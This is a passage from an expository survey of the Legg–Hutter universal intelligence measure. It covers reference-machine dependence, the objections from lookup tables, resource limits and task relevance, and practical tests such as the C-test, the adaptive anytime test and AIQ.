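| Indifference prior for *m* rounds | *m* | Few, if *m* has a short description |
| Dogmatic prior for a complicated policy, ε = 0.01 | 7 | Many, since they include the policy |
| Dogmatic prior for "always press the same button", ε = 0.01 | 7 | Few |

The last row is a serious problem for the proposal. The compiler in the right-hand column needs enough bits to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, plus a constant. A policy of pressing one button and an ε of 0.01 both take very few bits to describe, so a machine that makes AIXI press one button for most of its life could pass in both directions. Requiring short compilers excludes complicated biases, but it may not exclude the stupidest policies, which tend to be simple.

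Leike and Hutter also object that a compiler is short or long only relative to another machine, so someone still has to choose that machine.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to remove the choice by letting the computers determine their own probabilities. He reasoned that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. The computer with the coin tosses can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single "1", but the ordinary one must read about a million particular bits to imitate it.

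This suggests a random walk among universal computers. At each step, the current computer reads a random bit and from then on behaves like some computer, perhaps a different one. If that computer is universal, the walk moves there. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal computer, the walk takes that bit. Natural computers should be easy to reach, so the walk should visit them often. If the share of time spent at each computer settled to fixed values, called a *stationary distribution*, those values would give every computer a probability without anyone choosing a reference machine.

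Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal computers. He constructed an endless series of computers in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A random walk that enters the series has a positive chance of moving along it forever. Müller compares the series to a computer virus that makes slightly modified copies of itself.

In his second proof, he relabels every computer's outputs with a fixed reversible rule, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s. The altered computers imitate one another just as the originals did, so the walk must give each one the same probability as its original. Any output string must then be as probable as infinitely many others, which is possible only if its probability is 0. But the probabilities of all the strings must add up to 1, so they can't all be 0.

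Müller found smaller sets of computers that do have a stationary distribution. But relabelling the outputs turns each set into another that works equally well, and nothing in the theory favours one over the other. He argues that any attempt to find a unique natural machine will face the same ambiguity, because the labels are a matter of convention. For example, a physicist describing a box of gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and the resulting strings can differ in complexity. Müller does not prove this general claim, but Leike and Hutter also regard the search as unsuccessful so far.

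For agents, the indifference prior already does something very similar to treating all labels alike, which might seem fairer. Its mask relabels the two actions separately in each round, and every agent ties because all the masks have equal weight.

### Practice before the test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the choice of machine "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" with the measure. One remedy they mention, from Legg and Hutter, is to let agents train on sample environments from the machine before the test. They say a very powerful agent such as AIXI would then score highly on any machine.

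This is a good answer to Corollary 14 if a failed practice run does no lasting harm, because an agent that meets the same trap in 99 samples out of 100 can learn to start with a different action. It is a poor answer to Corollary 13, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior expects disobedience during practice to bring zero reward in the test as well. It will obey throughout its training and never find out that it was wrong, unless someone shows it the results of other agents' actions or makes it try those actions.

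Letting agents practice before the test also doesn't remove the measure's bias. On Hibbard's chess machine, nearly all the samples are chess, so the agents prepare for a chess test and their scores still measure chess ability. Legg and Veness accept that the choice of machine remains important for agents more limited than AIXI, which include every agent anyone can build.

For prediction, the idea of learning the machine from samples can be made precise. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) assigns a starting probability to every universal machine and updates these probabilities on a set of sequences from one source. The total excess loss from not knowing which machine generated the data is at most −log₂ of that machine's starting probability. If that probability is 2^−500, the excess is at most 500 bits over the whole dataset, or an average of half a bit per sequence for 1,000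 sequences.

Young also proves that averaging over all universal machines in this way is equivalent to using a single universal machine. As he acknowledges, choosing the initial probabilities therefore amounts to choosing a machine. These probabilities matter less as data accumulate, but this guarantee is again for a predictor whose actions don't affect the data it receives.

### Adding exploration

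Leike and Hutter trace the problem to AIXI's lack of exploration. An agent that is forced to explore will eventually try the forbidden action and discover that it does not lead to hell. For example, BayesExp's average loss shrinks to zero on every reference machine.

The drawback of asymptotic optimality is that it always exposes an agent to danger from traps. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) reduces this danger with a Bayesian agent that explores by handing control to a mentor. The expected number of rounds it hands over in the first *T* is on the order of T^(2/3) × log T, a share that shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. One of the agent's guarantees still depends on how much weight the prior gives the true environment, so the choice of universal computer still matters.

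Exploration also does not correct a measure biased by the tester's prior, although it can help an agent overcome its own bad prior. In Corollary 14, the first action decides the outcome, before the agent has had any chance to explore. On a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01, an agent that explores in the first round scores at most 0.005, because ν gives it no reward and ξ has a weight of only 0.005.

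### Choosing a machine on purpose

Some recent work accepts that no machine is neutral and looks for a good reason to choose one. Ebtekar and colleagues give their reference machine a store of available information. If a learner knows of a better machine, the store can include an interpreter for it, which a short program can find and run. The original choice of machine then matters little, and what counts as simple depends on what information the learner can access. For example, the title could serve as a short description of *Hamlet* if the reader has a copy.

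This is a reasonable basis for choosing a prior, but the theorem that supports it limits prediction loss and does not cover agents that act. However large an agent's library is, a designer could still give it a dogmatic prior by putting half the weight on hell. To use the idea in an intelligence test, testers would also have to decide whose knowledge to include. A score based on one tester's library in 2026 would be relative to that library, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale.

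Meulemans and colleagues say that their embedded agent replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary reference machine. Their theorem linking the agent's policy to its surroundings holds on every machine, but it gives no basis for choosing which machine to use for a score.

Another approach is to make the machine resemble the real world. Legg and Veness point out that a machine like the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one like Prolog would give more weight to those based on logical rules. A more elaborate machine could include three-dimensional space and basic physics, so that a challenge's weight reflected how often it occurs in reality. They considered this too difficult for a first test and used a very simple machine instead. Minor changes to that machine made little difference to the results.

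Hibbard's remedy is similar. He would write environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, because physical quantities are mostly numerical and tend to change smoothly. He would also set a minimum program length, so that a few tiny programs can't dominate the score, and a maximum, so that the number of environments is finite. The tester could then even give complex environments more weight than simple ones.

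Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, wrote in 2026 that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it. The data would then largely replace the reference machine in determining which environments the system treats as likely. A measure of intelligence could similarly weight environments by how common they are in some large sample of the world, but two testers with different samples could still rank the same agents differently.

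## Whether the Legg–Hutter measure captures general problem-solving

If testers agreed on one reference machine, every agent would have a single score, and nobody could reverse a ranking by switching machines. The score could still fail to measure general problem-solving. Critics have objected to the agents the measure ranks highly, to its omission of the resources an agent uses, to the environments it averages over, and to the idea that intelligence has a single scale.

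### Look-up tables

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous table. The table has a sensible response to everything a person could say during a Turing test, so the machine would pass as human. Block concluded that a machine can behave intelligently without being intelligent.

The same objection applies to the Legg–Hutter measure. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that a program can come close to AIXI's score by using a lookup table for the first *k* rounds and repeating a single action after that. The same proof shows that a program of this kind can come close to any other policy's score.

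The size of the table is easy to work out. Suppose each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. All the rounds after the first *k* then make up a fraction 0.99^k of the total, so two policies that agree for *k* rounds have scores within 0.99^k of each other. Getting this below 0.01 takes 459 rounds. If there are only two possible percepts, the table needs one entry for the first action, two for the second, four for the third and so on:

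1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^458 = 2^459 − 1, or about 10^138 entries

The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody will build this table.

Legg and Hutter accept that the table would deserve its score, because they do not care whether an agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments uses a brilliant algorithm or an absurdly large table. They give the same answer to John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Υ already counts any understanding that improves performance in some environment, and Legg and Hutter say it is not even clear how to define understanding that has no measurable effect. The computer scientist David Dowe prefers a test that also requires the system to have a compressed representation of what it knows. This excludes the table, but the tester then has to look inside the machine.

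For a measure of problem-solving, Legg and Hutter's answer is mostly convincing, because the table does solve the problems. But an outside observer could see a weakness in the table, which repeats the same action from round 460 onwards whatever happens. This barely lowers its score because those rounds count for so little. If each round instead counted 0.999 times as much as the one before, the first 459 rounds would make up only 37 percent of the total, and a table would have to cover 4,603 rounds to come within 0.01. A good enough table exists for any given discount rate, but no single table is good enough for all of them. Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula has no discount, but a long enough table can still approach AIXI's score, because an environment that can give at most 1 in total reward must eventually give very little.

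The formal measure is harder to game with a lookup table than an ordinary exam is, because the table would have to be much larger. A table that answers 100 known exam questions needs only 100 entries.

### Computing resources

The obvious way to exclude the table is to make efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. Several of the definitions Legg and Hutter collected do this. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under that definition, AIXI would not count as intelligent, let alone as the limit of intelligence, because it has unlimited computing power.

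Legg and Hutter reply that a resource limit is either superfluous or wrong. If every possible machine has limited resources, the definition does not need to mention the limit. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had computing power to spare. They object similarly to a definition by Warren Smith, which allows only problems that a computer can still solve in a reasonable time as the problems get larger. They argue that a machine that could also solve some harder problems would surely be more intelligent, so a practical limit on today's tests should not be part of the definition. They regard efficiency, the amount of intelligence a system achieves per unit of computation, as a central goal of AI research but a separate quantity from intelligence.

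The claim that a resource limit would be superfluous is weaker than it looks, because resource limits affect any real system's score through a deadline that the formula omits and the tester has to choose. Υ scores a policy, which is a mathematical function from histories to actions and takes no time to produce its output, but a real machine needs time to compute each action. If a machine needs an hour per move and the tester allows ten seconds, its policy in the test is to do nothing, and it gets that policy's low score. If the tester allows an hour, the machine has a different policy and possibly a very high score.

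In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard (2011) discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel to adjust an agent's score for the computing resources it uses. Hibbard finds the idea interesting but also sees a use for measuring whether an agent succeeds at all, regardless of the resources it uses. Someone who wants a cure for a disease may care more about whether the agent succeeds, while someone paying for a million routine tasks would want the adjusted score.

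Υ rewards agents for learning in fewer rounds, but not for using less electricity. An agent that needs fewer rounds to learn an environment loses less reward while learning, so it scores higher than a slower learner with the same final performance.

### The weight of simple environments

Alexander objects that the measure is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. He says, without giving a proof, that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100 bits.

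*A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (Chaitin, 1975) shows that fewer than 2^n strings have a complexity below *n* bits, so only finitely many of the infinitely many computable environments can be that simple. It does not follow that the more complex environments have little joint weight, because there are so many of them that their weights could still add up to a large total.

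That joint weight can be estimated by counting. No program can be the beginning of another, so a program has to contain enough information to show where it ends. For a program of *k* bits, this takes about K(k) bits, where K(k) is the complexity of the number *k* itself. The remaining k − K(k) bits are free to vary, which gives about 2^(k−K(k)) environments of complexity *k*. Each has a weight of 2^−k, so up to a constant factor:

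joint weight ≈ 2^(k−K(k)) × 2^−k = 2^−K(k)

The combined weight of all environments of complexity k falls very slowly as k grows, because even large numbers have short descriptions. Results in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) imply that K(k) is at most log₂ k + 2 log₂ log₂ k, plus a constant. For k = 1,000,000, this bound is about 29 bits, ignoring the constant. All the environments with a complexity of a million bits therefore have a combined weight of about 2^−29, although each one has a weight of only 2^−1,000,000.

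If that bound is treated as an estimate of K(k), and the count starts at two bits, the weight above various levels of complexity is:

| Complexity | Share of total weight above it |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 10% |
| 1,000 bits | 7% |
| 1 million bits | 3% |
| 4 × 10²⁰ bits | 1% |

On this estimate, environments with complexity above 100 bits have only a tenth of the weight, but that could easily determine how two agents rank if both do well in simple environments.

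Whether Alexander's claim holds depends on the reference machine, because the constants that the estimate leaves out vary with the machine and could change these figures greatly. On Hibbard's chess machine, one environment has a one-bit program and half the weight, so the claim holds by a wide margin. On Leike and Hutter's indifference machine for a lifetime of 200 rounds, every program is longer than 200 bits, so environments above 100 bits determine the whole score and the claim fails.

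Hibbard states the objection more carefully. For any small number ε, all environments above some level of complexity together count for less than ε. This holds on every machine because the weights have a finite sum. But that level may be extremely high. In the table, the level for 1 percent corresponds to a program of nearly 50 billion gigabytes.

The measure gives complex environments more weight than Alexander suggests, but a better objection is that much of that weight may go to arbitrary detail. The easiest way to get a huge number of 1,000-bit environments is to take a short program and attach random data to it. For example, a simple environment could reward only an agent that enters a particular 900-bit password. Each of the 2^900 possible passwords gives a different environment, and the agent has no way to work out the right one. Environments made from a short program and random data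 account for a share of the joint weight that does not shrink as complexity grows. Some of them could test memory by revealing the data first, but many would defeat every agent equally. Cowsik and colleagues' search of random programs supports this objection, since the fixed prior rarely produced anything interesting.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the formula for using the universal distribution instead of an actual measure of difficulty. Hibbard's alternative ranks agents by the hardest level they can pass in a guessing game. In each round, the agent and the environment each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice, and the agent wins if the choices match. The environment can react to the agent's earlier choices, so it may be designed to prevent matches. An agent passes an environment if it wins every round from some point on. Level *m* contains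 every environment with at most *m* internal states, and an agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes all of them. If two agents reach the same level, the one that needed fewer rounds is more intelligent.

This solves the problem of easy environments and gives agents time to learn, which Hibbard considers another thing Υ fails to do. He proves that, for any given level, some agent can pass it. The agent in this proof lists every environment at that level, simulates them all, and crosses out each one that makes a wrong prediction. But there are ten billion possible rule tables for an environment with five states, and an agent that fails against just one of them cannot reach level five. The agent in the proof is also a brute-force search through a list, which is hardly closer to most people's idea of intelligence than Block's table.

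### Tasks that matter to nobody

A computable environment might reward the agent whenever its last seven actions, read as a binary number, form a prime. Another might give that reward only on every eleventh round. Nearly all computable tasks are like this and have no practical use. Being good at such tasks could give an agent a higher Υ than another agent that is far better at medicine and plumbing.

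Alexander answers a version of this objection, about environments that can never occur, with a thought experiment. A world chess champion is on the *Titanic* as it sinks and will almost certainly never play again. Alexander thinks the champion's skill is still relevant to their intelligence, though he concedes that the answer could go either way. The example shows that an ability can count even if its owner will never use it. But people chose to play chess because they find it interesting, and they have no such reason to care about a random computable task.

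Legg and Hutter used the measure again in *From AGI to ASI*, written with Genewein and other colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper discusses how AI might progress from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it places at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. To illustrate the scale, it describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster.

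These are comparisons with people on tasks that people care about. Genewein and colleagues take from the Legg–Hutter score only the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with AIXI at the far end, so the exact thresholds for AGI and ASI do not matter much. They use the score to reason about what happens as the range of tasks widens, and say they do not use it literally.

They also suggest meeting the objection by restricting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". Schaul and colleagues point out that the formula still defines a measure when the set of environments is smaller. However, excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees and require strong assumptions about which tasks will ever matter. A softer version keeps every computable task but gives the relevant ones more weight, which Genewein and colleagues note can be done by choosing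 a different reference machine. The problem of relevance then becomes the problem of choosing a machine, and a measure that reflects human interests can't have the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted.

AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no experience, so Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison is with a language model's design together with its training algorithm. The evaluation should count performance over the whole lifetime, including training. A model that has already finished training should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised method such as a large transformer may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but as the set of tasks widens, AIXI must eventually outperform it if AIXI has all the training data too.

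Υ scores a trained model like any other policy, from the first round of the test, regardless of how the model was produced. Two models could therefore have the same score even if one needed a thousand times as much training data. If problem-solving ability means being able to get things done now, that difference should not affect the score. If it means being able to handle something new, the amount of earlier experience matters, and the AI researcher François Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency tries to account for it.

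### Goals as rewards

The Legg–Hutter measure assumes that a number can represent success. Numerical rewards can represent more goals than they might seem to. Alexander gives the example of a video game in which the agent sees the screen and acts by pressing buttons. The reward is the change in the on-screen score, so the rewards add up to the final score. If only the outcome matters, the environment can give no reward until the end. The reward can also depend on everything that has happened so far, so "visit every room without entering any twice" is as easy to set as "reach the exit".

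Goals that have no end are harder to express as rewards. Suppose the goal is never to break a promise. The reward cannot come at the end, because there is no end, and Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula does not allow punishments. The environment could give a reward of 1/2 for keeping promises in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, stopping as soon as the agent breaks one. But an agent that breaks a promise in the tenth round has already earned 0.998, almost as much as an agent that never does. The agent is therefore rewarded for delaying a broken promise, which is a different goal from never breaking one.

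Alexander and Hutter's version of the measure, with rewards between −1 and 1, easily handles this case with an environment that gives −1 the first time the agent breaks a promise and 0 in every other round. But punishments raise another difficulty, which Alexander noticed when he compared an agent with a more cautious copy of itself. Once the copy has collected a total reward of 1, it skips every later turn for a reward of 0. The original does at least as well as the copy in every environment if rewards are never negative, but if punishments are possible, the original might collect 1 and then lose it.

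Suppose there are ten equally weighted environments, and carrying on gains another 1 in nine of them but loses 5 in the tenth. Carrying on gains 0.4 on average, so a measure based on expected reward ranks the bold original higher. Someone who could not tolerate the loss would rank the cautious copy higher. Alexander concludes that which agent is more intelligent should depend on how risk-averse we are, and he expects risk aversion to be only one of many hidden parameters.

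A defender of rewards can build caution into the environment. If one agent always ends with 0.5 and another ends with 1 or 0 at the toss of a coin, their expected rewards are equal. If the reward is instead the square root of the final result, the first agent gets 0.71 and the second averages 0.5. Rewards can represent many attitudes to risk, but the formula doesn't specify one, so the tester has to decide how much caution to build in.

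Rewards are also an odd way to give a task to a system that can read. People usually give a language model its task in words, but a Legg–Hutter agent has to discover its goal from its rewards unless its observations happen to contain instructions it can understand. The program for an environment that gives instructions in English must contain enough English to state the task, so the program is long and the environment gets very little weight. Following written instructions, which is most of what people want from current AI systems, therefore adds almost nothing to an agent's Υ score.

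Some critics complain that the formula leaves out creativity, emotion or consciousness. Legg and Hutter reply, as they did to Searle, that such qualities matter to them only if they affect performance in some well-defined environment. Alexander agrees that a tester can design environments intended to reward creativity, and that an agent would have to be creative, or seem so, to do well in many of them. He says "intended" because assuming that the environments succeed would beg the question. He limits his own version to judging machines for well-defined, unemotional tasks, and warns that applying it to humans could be dangerous.

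### One scale or many

Υ combines performance in every environment into one number. People have long disputed whether this makes sense, and *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that the dispute underlies many current disagreements about AI. In the paper's terms, intelligence realists hold that a single universal process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists think that there are many kinds of intelligence, each of which makes sense only in its own context, and that ranking them against one another is impossible or meaningless. The paper treats these views as the ends of a spectrum and places AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure at the realist end.

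Pluralists cite the desert ant as one example. It finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which works very well in a desert with no landmarks, but an animal in a forest full of obstacles does much better navigating by landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere. Realists reply that both methods are approximate solutions to one problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "path planning", and that the ant and the forest animal face different problems because they are different animals in different places.

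Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If intelligence is whatever enables a creature to cope with its own surroundings, every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

The Legg–Hutter measure is less realist than this classification suggests. Adding up rewards from different environments does assume that they can be compared. But the measure ranks systems by their results, and Legg and Hutter accept that a giant lookup table could score highly, so they cannot also be claiming that intelligence is one particular kind of process.

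The mathematics also gives pluralists some support. Since every policy is Pareto optimal, any two agents that earn different amounts somewhere each beat the other in some environment, so their ranking depends entirely on the weight given to each environment. The ant, for example, comes first only if deserts get enough weight relative to forests. Alexander draws a moderate conclusion from a similar dependence in his voting method, where different sets of voters can rank the same two agents differently. He suggests that these sets may measure different types of intelligence, and he considers it an advantage of his approach that it offers a family of comparisons instead of one.

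A common factor in the test scores of many AI systems would support the realists, but only for the tasks and systems tested. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to be far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others, even though the ideal score rises smoothly as computing power grows. Two systems with equal scores could have very different strengths, and a user choosing between them would need to know what those strengths were.

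The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers both sides of a public argument in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers over whether general intelligence exists at all. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. As evidence, he said that people play chess badly compared with machines because they cannot remember enough possible lines of play.

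Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. But he called a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and large AI models are approximately like this. On chess, he found it more impressive that people had invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

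LeCun was talking mostly about how well people perform across all possible tasks, and Hassabis about what they could eventually learn. Υ is closer to what LeCun meant, because it counts the reward an agent earns. An agent that could learn anything but needed a billion years for each task would be general in Hassabis's sense, but would score very low on any test that discounts later rewards. Being able to compute anything computable is also a very weak requirement, since the simplest universal Turing machine meets it and solves no problems until someone writes a program for it.

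LeCun is sceptical about generality, but his idea of intelligence is fairly similar to Hutter's. He describes it as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan, which also describes how AIXI works. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is harder to fit into the formula. Υ can give an agent credit for winning at chess, but the people who invented the game did so without their environment setting them the task.

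## Tests built from the formal measures

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because it involves infinitely many environments, endless interactions and an incomputable measure of complexity. A practical test needs a finite sample of problems, a time limit and a computable measure of complexity. It also needs a baseline, so that an agent acting at random gets a known score, usually zero. Researchers have built several such tests since the late 1990s, and the results depend heavily on the sample, time limit and complexity measure they chose.

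### A complexity that computers can calculate

Many of the tests use a measure that Leonid Levin proposed in 1973. It is written Kt, and it charges a program for its running time as well as its length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂(running time of p), over all programs p that output x

In Kt, each doubling of a program's running time counts as one extra bit of length. Suppose only two programs print a certain sequence. The first is 10 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, and the second is 15 bits long and takes 8 steps. The first totals 10 + 10 = 20 bits and the second 15 + 3 = 18, so the sequence's Kt is 18, although its Kolmogorov complexity is 10.

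A computer can find Kt because the search is finite. If a program that simply lists the sequence shows that Kt is at most 30 bits, no program that is longer than 30 bits or runs for more than 2³⁰ steps can beat it. The search can still be very slow. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program in one of these tests required running more than two trillion programs.

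Kt also works as a measure of difficulty, as Hernández-Orallo (2026) explains in *Artificiality's First Exam*. Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. If a program of length *l* gives the answer in *t* steps, the search finds it after at most about 2^l × t steps, a number whose base-2 logarithm is *l* + log₂ *t*. Each extra bit of Kt therefore doubles the limit on how long a blind search could take. Legg and Hutter point out that the invariance theorem holds for Kt only if the universal machines can imitate each other with at most a proportional slowdown.

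### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Kt in 1998 to build the C-test, in which the C stands for comprehension. It looks like part of an ordinary IQ test. The subject sees a series of letters and has to continue it, but the difficulty of each item comes from a calculation instead of from how many people got it right. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three sample items:

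| Complexity | Sequence | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The first sequence moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between two simpler sequences, one running backwards from *a* (a, z, y, x) and the other skipping every second letter (a, c, e, g).

A sequence can have more than one reasonable continuation, so the C-test accepts an item only if no program of similar complexity to the intended one fits the visible letters and continues differently. For example, it rejects a, b, b, c, c because two about equally simple rules fit. The next letter is *c* under "one *a*, two *b*s, three *c*s" and *d* under "one *a*, then every letter twice". This check also reduces the influence of the reference machine, because changing the machine slightly is unlikely to reverse a large difference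 in complexity.

The complexity of an item is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates it. The test used items with complexities from 7 to 14. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, say that items below 7 looked trivial and those above 14 were a real challenge even for the test's designers.

When people took the C-test, their success was related to the calculated difficulty of the items, and their scores correlated strongly with their IQ test results. The first result is more impressive because the difficulty was calculated without any data about people. The correlation with IQ is weaker evidence than it sounds. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the experiment amateur and say that many other difficult tasks would also correlate with IQ, as Spearman's discovery suggests. A small program written to answer IQ questions can also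 score slightly better than people on C-tests.

The scoring differs from the Legg–Hutter measure in an important way:

score = the sum of h^e × (share of items correct at difficulty h) over all difficulties h

The tester chooses the exponent *e*. If it is 0, every level of difficulty counts equally, and if it is 1, an item of difficulty 14 counts twice as much as one of difficulty 7. Suppose one person solves every item at levels 7 to 10 and nothing harder, while another solves half the items at every level from 7 to 14. They tie at 4 points when *e* is 0, but the second person wins by 42 points to 34 when *e* is 1. Υ gives each simple environment more weight than each complex one. In contrast, Hernández-Orallo (2014) thinks most people would want harder problems to count for at least as much as easy ones (*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*).

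Legg and Hutter regard the C-test as related to their own measure, Υ, but passive. Hernández-Orallo disputes that Υ is the natural extension of the C-test. In a sequence problem, the program that generates the letters is both the task and the solution, so its complexity is also the problem's difficulty. An interactive environment can be complex without being difficult, as in Legg and Hutter's example of a complex environment that always gives full reward. He would therefore grade an environment by the complexity of the simplest policy that does acceptably well in it.

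The test also leaves out everything that depends on acting. Legg and Veness consider it incomplete as a test of intelligence because the subject never has to decide whether to explore.

### A test that adapts to the subject

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and the computer scientist David Dowe designed an interactive test for any subject, from an ape to a program that makes a million moves a second. They called it an *anytime* test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

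Picking environments at random from the universal prior would waste much of the session. If the reference machine has a one-bit program, half of all draws would produce the same environment, and many other environments would give every agent the same reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore admit only environments that meet two conditions.

An environment must be *balanced*, meaning that its rewards range from −1 to 1 and a random agent's expected total reward is zero. Without this condition, an agent that had learned nothing could score higher just because an environment gave mostly positive rewards. Alexander and Hutter later got a similar baseline by pairing each environment with its opposite, but here each environment must be balanced on its own.

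The environment must also be *reward-sensitive*, meaning that at every point the agent has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. The agent can still make a mistake it can't undo, as long as its later choices continue to affect its reward. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest fixing this by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25.

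The second condition also rules out the "hell" in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where the reward stays at zero whatever the agent does. But a designer could still build a hell in which good choices earned a trillionth of a point, unless the tester also set a minimum difference in reward.

The test begins with an environment of complexity 1 and allows the agent one microsecond in it. After each environment, it updates both settings:

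new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)

new time = old time × 1.5

An agent that averages 0.4 at complexity 10 moves up to 12, and one that averages −0.4 moves down to 8. The time for each environment always grows, so the test reaches a slow subject's pace even if that pace isn't known in advance. By my arithmetic, a person's first 35 environments would each last less than a second and take about three seconds in total. After that the environments lengthen quickly, and in a 20-minute test the last one would take almost seven minutes.

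Several details of the test are meant to stop cheating. An agent might do well in easy environments, then fail on purpose to get more easy ones. The complexity falls in proportion to the negative reward, so an agent has to lose many points to lower it by much. An agent might also act at random until it gets a reward by luck, then do nothing. To prevent this, the test counts fewer of an agent's moves the longer it has been idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first two seconds of a ten-second session and then stops, only the first two moves count.

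The final score is the average reward over all the environments and does not include the complexity the agent reached, which seems to me a weakness. If an agent settled at one level of complexity, its wins and losses would have to roughly cancel out, so its later rewards would average close to zero whether that level was 10 or 1,000. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the level to keep rising instead, because complex environments contain simple patterns that an intelligent agent can exploit. They leave open how long a person or an ape would need to get a reliable score.

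### Twenty people against a simple algorithm

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried out a simplified version without the adaptive part. Each test had seven environments, each made up of three to nine cells that the subject could move between. Two characters, Good and Evil, also moved between cells, leaving rewards and penalties in the ones they visited. Each repeated the same short list of moves, so a subject who worked out the pattern could follow Good and avoid Evil. The smallest environment lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together lasted 350.

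The human subjects were 20 students and staff from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that didn't indicate which character was which. The artificial subject was *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates it after every step.

| | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |
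| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

The difference was not statistically significant (P = .506). If people and Q-learning were equally good at these tasks, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. A sample of 20 can't show that they are exactly equal, but the results give no sign of the large advantage that humans should have had in 2011 on a test of general intelligence.

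The comparison favoured the algorithm in some ways. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and kept the best one. People had no such preparation, though they could carry over what they learned from one environment to the next. Both people and Q-learning did worse when the moves of Good and Evil were more complex, meaning harder to compress. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

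Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They suspected that the choice of environments was the reason. In their view, the universal distribution produces too many simple patterns and too little rich interaction, so people have no chance to use their social abilities or build on earlier knowledge. They wanted new distributions that favour environments where such abilities help.

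Legg and Veness gave nearly the opposite explanation, that the pilot had moved too far from the universal distribution because its environments came from small random networks instead of programs on a universal machine. They suspected that the resulting patterns were simple and random, which suits algorithms better than people.

The details of the pilot support Legg and Veness on this point. The program that generated the environments chose each move of Good and Evil uniformly at random, so most of the patterns had no rule behind them and the subject could only memorise them. The result is therefore good evidence against this way of generating environments, but much weaker evidence against the Legg–Hutter measure. The pilot did not test whether people would beat Q-learning in environments made from random programs.

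### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) in 2011. It estimates Υ by generating random programs, running each one as an environment and averaging the agent's rewards. The average needs no weights because the random process already produces short programs more often than long ones. Sampling programs also avoids the slow search for the shortest program that produces each environment, but the tester doesn't learn how complex any particular environment is.

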